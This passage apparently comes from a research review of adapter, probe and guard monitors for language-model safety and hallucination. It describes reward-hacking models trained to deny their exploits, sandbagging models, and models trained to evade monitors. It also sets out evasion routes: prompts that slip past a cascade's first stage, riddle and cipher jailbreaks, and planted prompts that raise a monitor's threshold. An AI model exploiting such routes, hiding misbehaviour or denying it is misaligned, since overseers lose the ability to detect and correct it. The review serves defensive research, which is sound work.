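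Kramár and colleagues at Google built a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that reads the same prompt. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The cascade can do better than either one because the probe and Flash make different mistakes.

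If an attacker finds a prompt that the first monitor in a cascade scores as harmless, the second monitor never checks it. Averages don't show this weakness, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a small loss of quality in the first stage could help an attacker a lot.

Cascades also save computation but not memory. A 4B guard takes 8 GB of a laptop's memory even if it processes only one exchange in 20. An activated adapter would be a natural second stage, because it needs about 38 MB and can use the cache that the base model has already filled. None of these studies tested a low-rank adapter in a cascade. However, a cascade with the single retrained layer as the first stage and the full model as the second cut the computation needed for monitoring more than tenfold, with no significant loss of accuracy.

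### Access, retraining and new kinds of harm

Only a guard model works without access to the base model's internals, so a company needs one to check answers from a model that another company runs. Adapters also need suitable serving software. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) points out that batching requests that use different adapters requires special GPU kernels, and that adapters compete with the KV cache for memory.

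A probe or adapter also works with only one set of base weights. When a company updates the model, it has to retrain the monitor, set new thresholds and repeat the safety tests. A guard model can stay in place, although its thresholds may need adjusting if the new model writes differently. A company that runs five models would need five adapters but perhaps only one guard.

Retraining can be quick, as it was for the hallucination adapters of Obeso and colleagues, but it is harder with long texts. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the hidden states no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. They avoided most of this cost by designing probes that learn from short texts and still work on long ones. It is an open question whether adapter monitors trained on short texts would also work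 on long ones.

Sharing most of the base model with the monitor is still more flexible than training the base model to monitor itself. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that self-monitoring could harm the model's other abilities, would make patching harder, and would complicate an already complex training process. With a separate branch, engineers can fix the monitor without changing the base model.

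A general language model that takes instructions has an advantage with new kinds of harm because it doesn't need retraining. Speculative Probing, like LoRA-Guard, needs new training for each new policy, with thousands of labelled examples per task. In the Gemini tests, 2.5 Flash, with only a written prompt, had a lower weighted error than any of the probes, at 2.0% against 2.5% for the best probe trained on short texts. But instructions don't always work. GPT-5.4-mini did little better than guessing on the two reasoning tasks, where trained probes did well.

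### Shared blind spots

A monitor built into the base model may fail on the same inputs as the base model. A small model that hasn't learned that two drugs are dangerous together can recommend the combination, and nothing in its hidden states will mark the advice as harmful. A hallucination monitor has the same problem with false claims that the model generates with high confidence. An attacker with access to the weights could also search for a single prompt that gets a harmful answer and keeps the monitor's score low. A separate guard is trained on different data and may be the stronger model, so it could catch problems that the base model hasn't learned to recognize.

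A model usually has to interpret a harmful request correctly to fulfil it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks how to capture "winter's breath", a code name for hydrochloric acid. To answer correctly, a model has to decode the riddle, and its hidden states probably contain the decoded meaning. A weaker guard model may fail to decode the riddle and classify it as harmless.

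Several experiments support this reply. Anthropic's single retrained layer did worse than the larger separate classifiers on data like its training set, but matched one of them on unfamiliar attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this match to the larger model underneath the layer. In *SingProbe Technical Report*, the probe's score on freely generated answers rose from 0.68 to 0.73 with a stronger base model, and its lead over the next-best method grew. The reference labels in that test came from the consensus of the other detectors, so the scores measure agreement with them. Kramár and colleagues also cite work by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher.

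The best evidence on independence comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and two separate guards using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, only slightly more than against the better guard. The probe's scores correlated less with that guard's scores than the two guards' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with that guard stopped more attacks than combining the two guards.

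This shows that a shared monitor and a separate one can complement each other. It doesn't show that the shared monitor is independent of the base model, because the comparison was between monitors. The two guards may also have been unusually similar, since both were Anthropic models fine-tuned on the same kind of data. The attackers also had not designed their prompts to fool this probe. The later 1,700 hours of testing did target a live system, but that system combined the probe with a guard.

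Whether low-rank adapters share the base model's blind spots has hardly been tested. An adapter may recover information that a probe would miss, but it still depends on what the frozen layers below it have computed. A direct test would take equally harmful requests, some that the base model refuses and some that it answers, and compare how often the monitor misses each kind. If it missed the answered requests more often, the monitor would share the model's blind spot and be least reliable where it is most needed.

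An adapter can also judge text from a different model (see the next section). It is then more independent of the model that wrote the text, but it has only the text to work from, as a guard does. For suspicious exchanges, Anthropic's production system uses evidence from both the model's activations and the text, weighting the probe at 55% and the guard at 45%.

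## How well adapter monitors hold up on new data, models and behaviours

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from test data that resembles the training data. A deployed monitor will also encounter prompts from new sources and kinds of error that were not in its training data. An operator may also want to use it to assess text from another model, or to detect when the base model is concealing what it is doing. Researchers have tested monitors in all of these situations, but they have tested new datasets much more thoroughly than concealment.

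### New datasets

Elesedy and colleagues trained LoRA-Guard, their second-pass monitor, only on BeaverTails, then ran it unchanged on two other datasets. OpenAI Moderation has 1,680 prompts without responses, and ToxicChat has users' conversations with Vicuna, an early open chat model.

| Monitor | OpenAI Moderation: AUPRC | Recall | False positive rate | ToxicChat: AUPRC | Recall | False positive rate |
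|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.1 8B | .86 | .56 | .51 | .36 | .41 | .05 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | .88 | .80 | .34 | .17 | .25 | .11 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | .94 | .79 | .17 | .32 | .21 | .02 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | – | – | – | .63 | .70 | – |

LoRA-Guard improved on guessing much more on ToxicChat than on OpenAI Moderation, although its AUPRC was lower on ToxicChat (.36 against .86). Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe examples. About 7% of the ToxicChat examples are unsafe, so .36 is roughly five times what guessing would give. On OpenAI Moderation, LoRA-Guard's precision of .83, together with the recall and false positive rate in the table, implies that about 82% of the examples are unsafe, so an AUPRC of .86 is hardly better than guessing. On that dataset, the monitor flagged 56% of the unsafe prompts and 51% of the safe ones.

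The same calculation for the two Llama Guard models gives about 61% unsafe, so the researchers may have scored the monitors on different versions of the data. They removed prompts with incomplete labels, and a difference in that step could explain the mismatch. The Llama Guard models clearly did better than LoRA-Guard, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Elesedy and colleagues attribute the false alarms to BeaverTails' low threshold for labelling text unsafe. That can't be the whole explanation, because a low threshold should also raise recall, and recall fell from .88 on BeaverTails to .56. The input format had also changed, since LoRA-Guard was trained on prompts paired with responses but tested on prompts alone. Chance also had a large effect on the results, with the 8B model's false positive rate varying by 29 percentage points across three training runs.

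All the monitors missed many of the unsafe examples in ToxicChat. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21% of them, about half as many as LoRA-Guard. Many of the unsafe examples pair an unsafe prompt with a refusal, and a guard that classifies only the last turn will label them safe. But scoring the prompts alone helped only slightly, and leaving out the jailbreak attempts did not help.

An activated adapter from Greenewald and colleagues, which detects jailbreaks that work by social manipulation, did far better on unfamiliar sources. They tested it on 3,282 prompts, about half of them harmless, from datasets they had not used in training. It caught 86.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless prompts, while an ordinary adapter caught 89.8% and wrongly flagged 1.1%. The activated adapter missed about a third more attacks, though Greenewald and colleagues see very little difference between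 the two.

The false positive rate was low, but it may be higher on ordinary traffic. All the harmless prompts came from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and they probably look much less like jailbreaks than some prompts from real users do.

Zibakhsh and colleagues tested ToRA, the monitor that shares the base model's decoding step, on benchmarks absent from its training sources. Its F1 averaged 2.7 points higher than that of the guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream for responses and 0.9 points higher for prompts. Both leads come mostly from XSTest. ToRA scored 1.8 points higher on one of the two remaining response benchmarks and 1.9 points lower on the other. On the three remaining prompt benchmarks, its lead averaged about 0.2 points.

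ToRA and the guard were level on average on the five response benchmarks whose training portions ToRA had used. If ToRA had merely learned patterns specific to its training datasets, it should have done better against the guard on these familiar sources than on new ones, so even a tie on new data is encouraging.

### Why a threshold can fail when the ranking holds up

ToRA's clearest failure was on responses in ExpGuard, a benchmark of specialised subjects, where its F1 was 3.2 points below the guard's. The two had a similar AUPRC, so ToRA ranked the responses about as well as the guard but applied the wrong threshold. Its training data included ExpGuard's training portion, so the benchmark was not new to it, but Zibakhsh and colleagues had set the threshold on two other datasets, WildGuard and Aegis 2.0.

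For example, suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for safe text and 4 for unsafe text. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the safe text and 95% of the unsafe text. On a new dataset, perhaps one full of medical terms, every score might rise by 1. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.998, but the monitor now flags 9% of the safe text. If every score instead falls by 1, false alarms almost vanish and recall drops to 75%. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) makes the same point about classifiers in general, that two sets of outputs can have identical AUCs but need very different thresholds.

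Shifts of this size occur in practice. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal states, including a linear probe. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless Dolly prompts, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. On Llama 2 7B, the probe flagged 19.8% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat. Another detector, which tracks how a prompt's hidden states compare with stored examples from layer to layer, flagged 23.6%. None of these detectors is an adapter, but the result is a reason to doubt any false positive rate based on Dolly, including the activated adapter's 1.3%.

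Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brings false alarms back to an acceptable rate, but it also shows that the detector misses some attacks. For some kinds of jailbreak, Tehabsim and colleagues found a high AUC but a low detection rate at the new threshold. Adding training examples of one kind of attack can also make a detector worse at catching others, so an operator needs to measure the detection rate for each kind separately.

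Updating the base model can have the same effect as new data. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on one version of a model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both to a later version. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations of update and test data, and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by at most 0.0058, so checking only the AUC would have missed these changes in the false positive rate.

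After the update, the operator can reset the threshold by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and using their scores. This needs no new labels, and it brought the average false positive rate back to within 4% of its target. But the stored prompts have to be trustworthy. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target false positive rate, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten planted harmful prompts can raise it to the level that harmful text scores. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

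Nobody appears to have repeated this with adapters. The shift could well be larger for them, because a model update changes both the layers the adapter is attached to and the hidden states its head reads.

Because scores shift on unfamiliar text, a monitor's score of 0.9 shouldn't be read as a 90% chance of harm. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes models that estimate how likely a guard's verdict is to be right. On 13 datasets held out of training, these models still ranked verdicts well, but even the best-calibrated one's estimates were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

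### New kinds of task

Obeso and colleagues trained their hallucination adapters, which stay on while the model writes, mainly on long factual answers and trivia. They also tested the adapters on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Recall is again the share of errors caught at a 10% false positive rate.

| | 8B: AUC | 8B: recall | 70B: AUC | 70B: recall |
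|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HealthBench** | | | | |
| Semantic entropy | 0.654 | 24% | 0.604 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.856 | 58% | 0.873 | 65% |
| Adapter monitor | 0.896 | 68% | 0.906 | 71% |
| **MATH** | | | | |
| Semantic entropy | 0.852 | 58% | 0.793 | 40% |
| Linear probe | 0.845 | 57% | 0.864 | 69% |
| Adapter monitor | 0.885 | 69% | 0.875 | 65% |

The HealthBench scores are almost identical to those on LongFact, so the change of subject did not noticeably reduce the monitor's performance. The test was mild in other respects, because the answers are still long and factual and the monitor's task is still to detect invented entities.

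MATH is a harder test of generalisation, because a wrong solution may contain no invented entity. Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token, and this predicted wrong answers fairly well. The result suggests that the monitors had learned to detect more than false names and dates. But part of the signal could come from length, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and a longer solution has more chances to contain a high-scoring token.

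On the 70B model, the adapters' AUC advantage over the linear probe shrank to 0.011, and at a 10% false positive rate they caught four percentage points fewer wrong solutions. Someone who needs few false alarms on mathematics would do better with the probe, which also leaves the text unchanged. Changing what counts as an error can worsen detection much more, as Ridder and colleagues found when they tested an older detector from the same team on document-based answers.

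Monitors trained on long answers also transfer better to short answers than monitors trained on short answers do to long ones. Obeso and colleagues showed this with linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of trivia-trained probes on trivia questions. Those trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, however many examples they had. This is a drawback because trivia answers take much less work to label. A trivia answer can be wrong in only one place, whereas a long answer mixes many true and false entities, which a probe trained only on trivia has not learned to separate. The researchers expect adapters to show the same pattern but did not test this.

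### Text from other models

A monitor attached to one model can also score text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues trained an adapter monitor on each of five models, using only that model's own answers, and tested every monitor on the answers of all five. AUC was usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's answers than on those of the monitor's own model. A monitor on Mistral Small 24B also did about as well after training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B as after training on Mistral's own, with AUC differences of at most 0.02.

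These monitors did not fail on text from a different model, whose hidden states they never receive. They must therefore rely mostly on the content of the text and their own base model's knowledge of the subject, rather than on traces of the writing model's uncertainty.

Monitors on larger models did better on text from every model, and all the monitors did better on text from smaller models. A larger model probably stores more facts to check the text against, and a small monitor can't identify an obscure statement from a larger model as true. However, the larger models also had larger adapters, which Obeso and colleagues note they did not control for. Adapter size can't explain why text from smaller models was easier to judge, because that comparison uses the same monitor on different texts.

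A company could use an adapter on an open model to check a closed model's answers. It would lose the speed advantage, because the open model would have to read all the text, as a guard model does. It would also need to set a new threshold for each model it checks, since the transfer test measured only AUC.

Safety monitors seem to transfer less evenly. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector with 20 million weights that reads a frozen model's hidden states and keeps a running memory of the risk. When the protected model was Qwen3-8B, training the detector on answers from the larger Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as training it on Qwen3-8B's own answers, but training it on answers from Llama 3.1 8B worked notably worse. The gap was largest when the detector had to flag harm during the answer, and mixing answers from several models reduced the gap. Model families differ in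 how they split text into tokens and phrase refusals, which could change where signs of harm appear in the text.

### Tests on old answers

Li and colleagues also object to how most researchers test streaming monitors. The usual test sets contain answers from early models or toxic text written by people, so the monitored model only processes text it didn't generate. Such tests can't measure how much harmful text the monitor would keep from users.

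The criticism applies to both of the safety adapters above. LoRA-Guard's training and test responses came from Alpaca-7B and Vicuna, while its base models were from the Llama 3 family. Zibakhsh and colleagues list the replay of existing responses among ToRA's limitations. A newer model's harmful responses are likely to be different. It might refuse at first and then give in, or include one dangerous step in an otherwise careful answer. The criticism applies less to the hallucination adapters, because Obeso and colleagues tested them on answers from the adapters' own base models and included such answers in the training data.

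Replaying the base model's own answers through ToRA would give the same scores as live monitoring, because ToRA doesn't change what the model writes and its score depends only on the tokens so far. Adapters that stay on can change the text, so they need a live test.

Li and colleagues built StreamGuardBench to provide more realistic data. They gave prompts from four safety datasets to ten open models, five of which also accept images, and had another language model, Kimi-K2, label most of the answers. The benchmark has 268,000 labelled prompt-answer pairs. A detector can be trained and tested on answers from the model it is meant to protect.

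The comparison included no low-rank adapter. The most similar method was DSA, which adds small trainable blocks that read every layer of the frozen model. On Qwen3-8B's answers to WildGuard prompts, DSA's F1 was 0.69 when it judged finished answers and 0.46 when any single token could trigger an alarm. Kelp scored 0.85 and 0.83. DSA was not designed for streaming, so its drop is another case of a monitor that was not trained on unfinished text. RoBERTa, an older text classifier with 125 million weights, scored higher than DSA on both tests (0.80 and 0.77) without reading the model's hidden states, so access to them does not guarantee better results.

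The team also measured how often a user would see a harmful answer. The rate was 16.5% without a monitor and 2.0% when the software replaced every answer that Kelp flagged with a refusal. The model's score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. Nobody has published a similar before-and-after figure for harmful answers with LoRA-Guard or ToRA.

### When the base model conceals what it is doing

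In all these tests, a careful reader could in principle find the fault in the text. Concealed misbehaviour is harder to detect, because the answer may look fine to anyone who doesn't know what the model is doing. A monitor inside the model might have an advantage here. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an adapter that writes reviews.

The adapter is off while the base model answers. The software then adds a special token and a short instruction, such as a statement that the model is now free to review its answer honestly, and turns the adapter on. The adapted model writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL. The software removes the review before the conversation continues, so the base model never reads it.

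Training required knowing when a model had misbehaved, even if its answer looked normal. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tasks with two versions of the system prompt, one neutral and one designed to cause a particular fault. To produce flattery, for example, the second version might tell the model not to upset the user. Claude was then told which prompt had produced each answer and reviewed the answers. The final data contained 28,321 examples from six models across 11 topics.

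The main test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to misbehave, following a design from Anthropic. They taught it to exploit a list of invented biases in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to deny doing so. One invented bias was a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. Half of the test answers exploited a bias.

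| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted model, no adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Original Llama 3.3 70B, no adapter | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Ordinary adapter, trained on the original Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Ordinary adapter, trained on the corrupted model's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Cache-sharing adapter, trained on the original Llama's answers | 78.0% | 91.5% |
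| Cache-sharing adapter, trained on the corrupted model's answers | 96.6% | 78.0% |

With an ordinary adapter, the model went from flagging none of its own exploits to flagging almost all of them. No training example contained any of the invented biases. Dietz and colleagues also left out all topics related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring system) when they trained adapters on the corrupted model's answers.

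The comparison with the original Llama exaggerates the benefit of hidden knowledge. That model hadn't learned about the biases, but it also hadn't been trained to write reviews. A fairer control would train the same adapter on the original Llama and give it the same answers to read. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a closely related control for deception probes, in which the lying model and its unmodified base read the same transcript. A detector that works only on the lying model must be responding to that model's internal state.

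The written reviews are better evidence than the scores. Many name the bias the model exploited, and some mention a fictional Oxford study by name. An outside reader couldn't know these details, so the adapter must be drawing on knowledge in the model's weights. It is less clear whether the adapter detects what the model was doing when it wrote a particular answer. An answer counted as an exploit if its content matched one of the biases, and a reviewer who knew the list could find matches in anyone's text. Testing the adapter on similar answers that a model that doesn't exploit the biases happened to write would help to settle this.

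The results also somewhat overstate the adapters' performance. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once, tried two to four instructions on it and reported the best result. If only one answer in 100 exploited a bias, instead of one in two, about 17% of the best adapter's alarms would be correct.

Sharing the base model's cache reduced overall accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points. In tests by Greenewald and colleagues, the same restriction lowered performance only slightly on average. Concealed misbehaviour may be harder for a cache-sharing adapter to detect because an ordinary adapter can amplify faint signs of misconduct as it rereads the answer. But one cache-sharing adapter caught as many exploits as the ordinary ones and raised more false alarms, so a better-chosen cutoff might recover part of the lost accuracy.

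### Behaviour the monitor never trained on

Dietz and colleagues also left whole topics out of training to test their adapter on new kinds of misconduct. On Qwen3-14B, the adapter classified 93.9% of answers correctly on familiar topics and 90.6% on new ones, while a linear probe's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 81.0%. This is some of the clearest evidence that adapters can generalise better than probes, although the adapter had the advantage of an instruction that specified which kind of fault to look for.

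The exception was made-up statistics, which the adapter detected very badly unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may internally represent that it is flattering a user, but not that a number it invented is false. The hallucination adapters learned to catch such errors from labels based on web searches, which don't require the model to represent its mistake.

Other adapters examine a model as a whole instead of single answers. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave hundreds of copies of one model a known quirk each, then trained a single adapter that makes any of them describe its quirk. They applied it to models with unfamiliar hidden behaviours:

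- On 56 models trained not to confess, an automated investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.
- On a reconstruction of Anthropic's reward-exploiting model, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours but never the aim behind them.
- On two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of the reports mentioned underperformance. So did 15.8% of the reports on models without this fault.

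The adapter was less effective on behaviour that the model already had before adapter training. In two such cases, the rate of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. A monitor meant to expose faults in its own base model would also have to detect behaviour that was there before adapter training.

Follow-up work found introspection adapters unreliable. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) applied one to seven models with different hidden behaviours. The share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the behaviour and how the model had acquired it. When the adapter failed, it usually described a behaviour the model didn't have, so an auditor couldn't tell from the report that it had failed. Training a separate adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data, gave some correct reports in all seven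 cases and about half as many false ones, but an outside auditor may not have access to that data.

### Actions by AI agents

Agents, which use tools and act over many steps, are harder to monitor because the evidence may be spread over a long record. In *DRAFT*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of monitor to judge recorded agent runs. One label for a whole run gives an adapter little indication of which step was dangerous. A plain low-rank adapter averaged 63.27% accuracy. Their design, which condenses the record into a set of vectors and then reads those together with the original, reached 91.18%. The difference suggests that the single-pass adapters described so far may not be enough for agents.

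A high detection rate can also be misleading. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) describes a probe on an agent that encountered planted malicious instructions. The probe raised an early alarm in all 141 runs in which the agent went on to do something unsafe, but also in all 99 runs in which the agent encountered such instructions and did nothing unsafe, and in 18 of 40 runs with no attack. It had learned to detect the attack rather than the agent's decision to comply. An adapter trained on the same labels could easily learn the same shortcut, so its tests need many runs in which the agent resists the attack.

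Nobody seems to have tested an adapter monitor on an agent's own actions as it takes them. The closest studies use other designs. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a score taken from the internal states of a separate guard model. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), adapters produce the reward hacking, and the monitor is a classifier on the model's hidden states. These tests also don't cover a model that has trained against its monitor. This can teach the model to avoid detection instead of misbehaving less. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measures how much deception goes undetected after such training.
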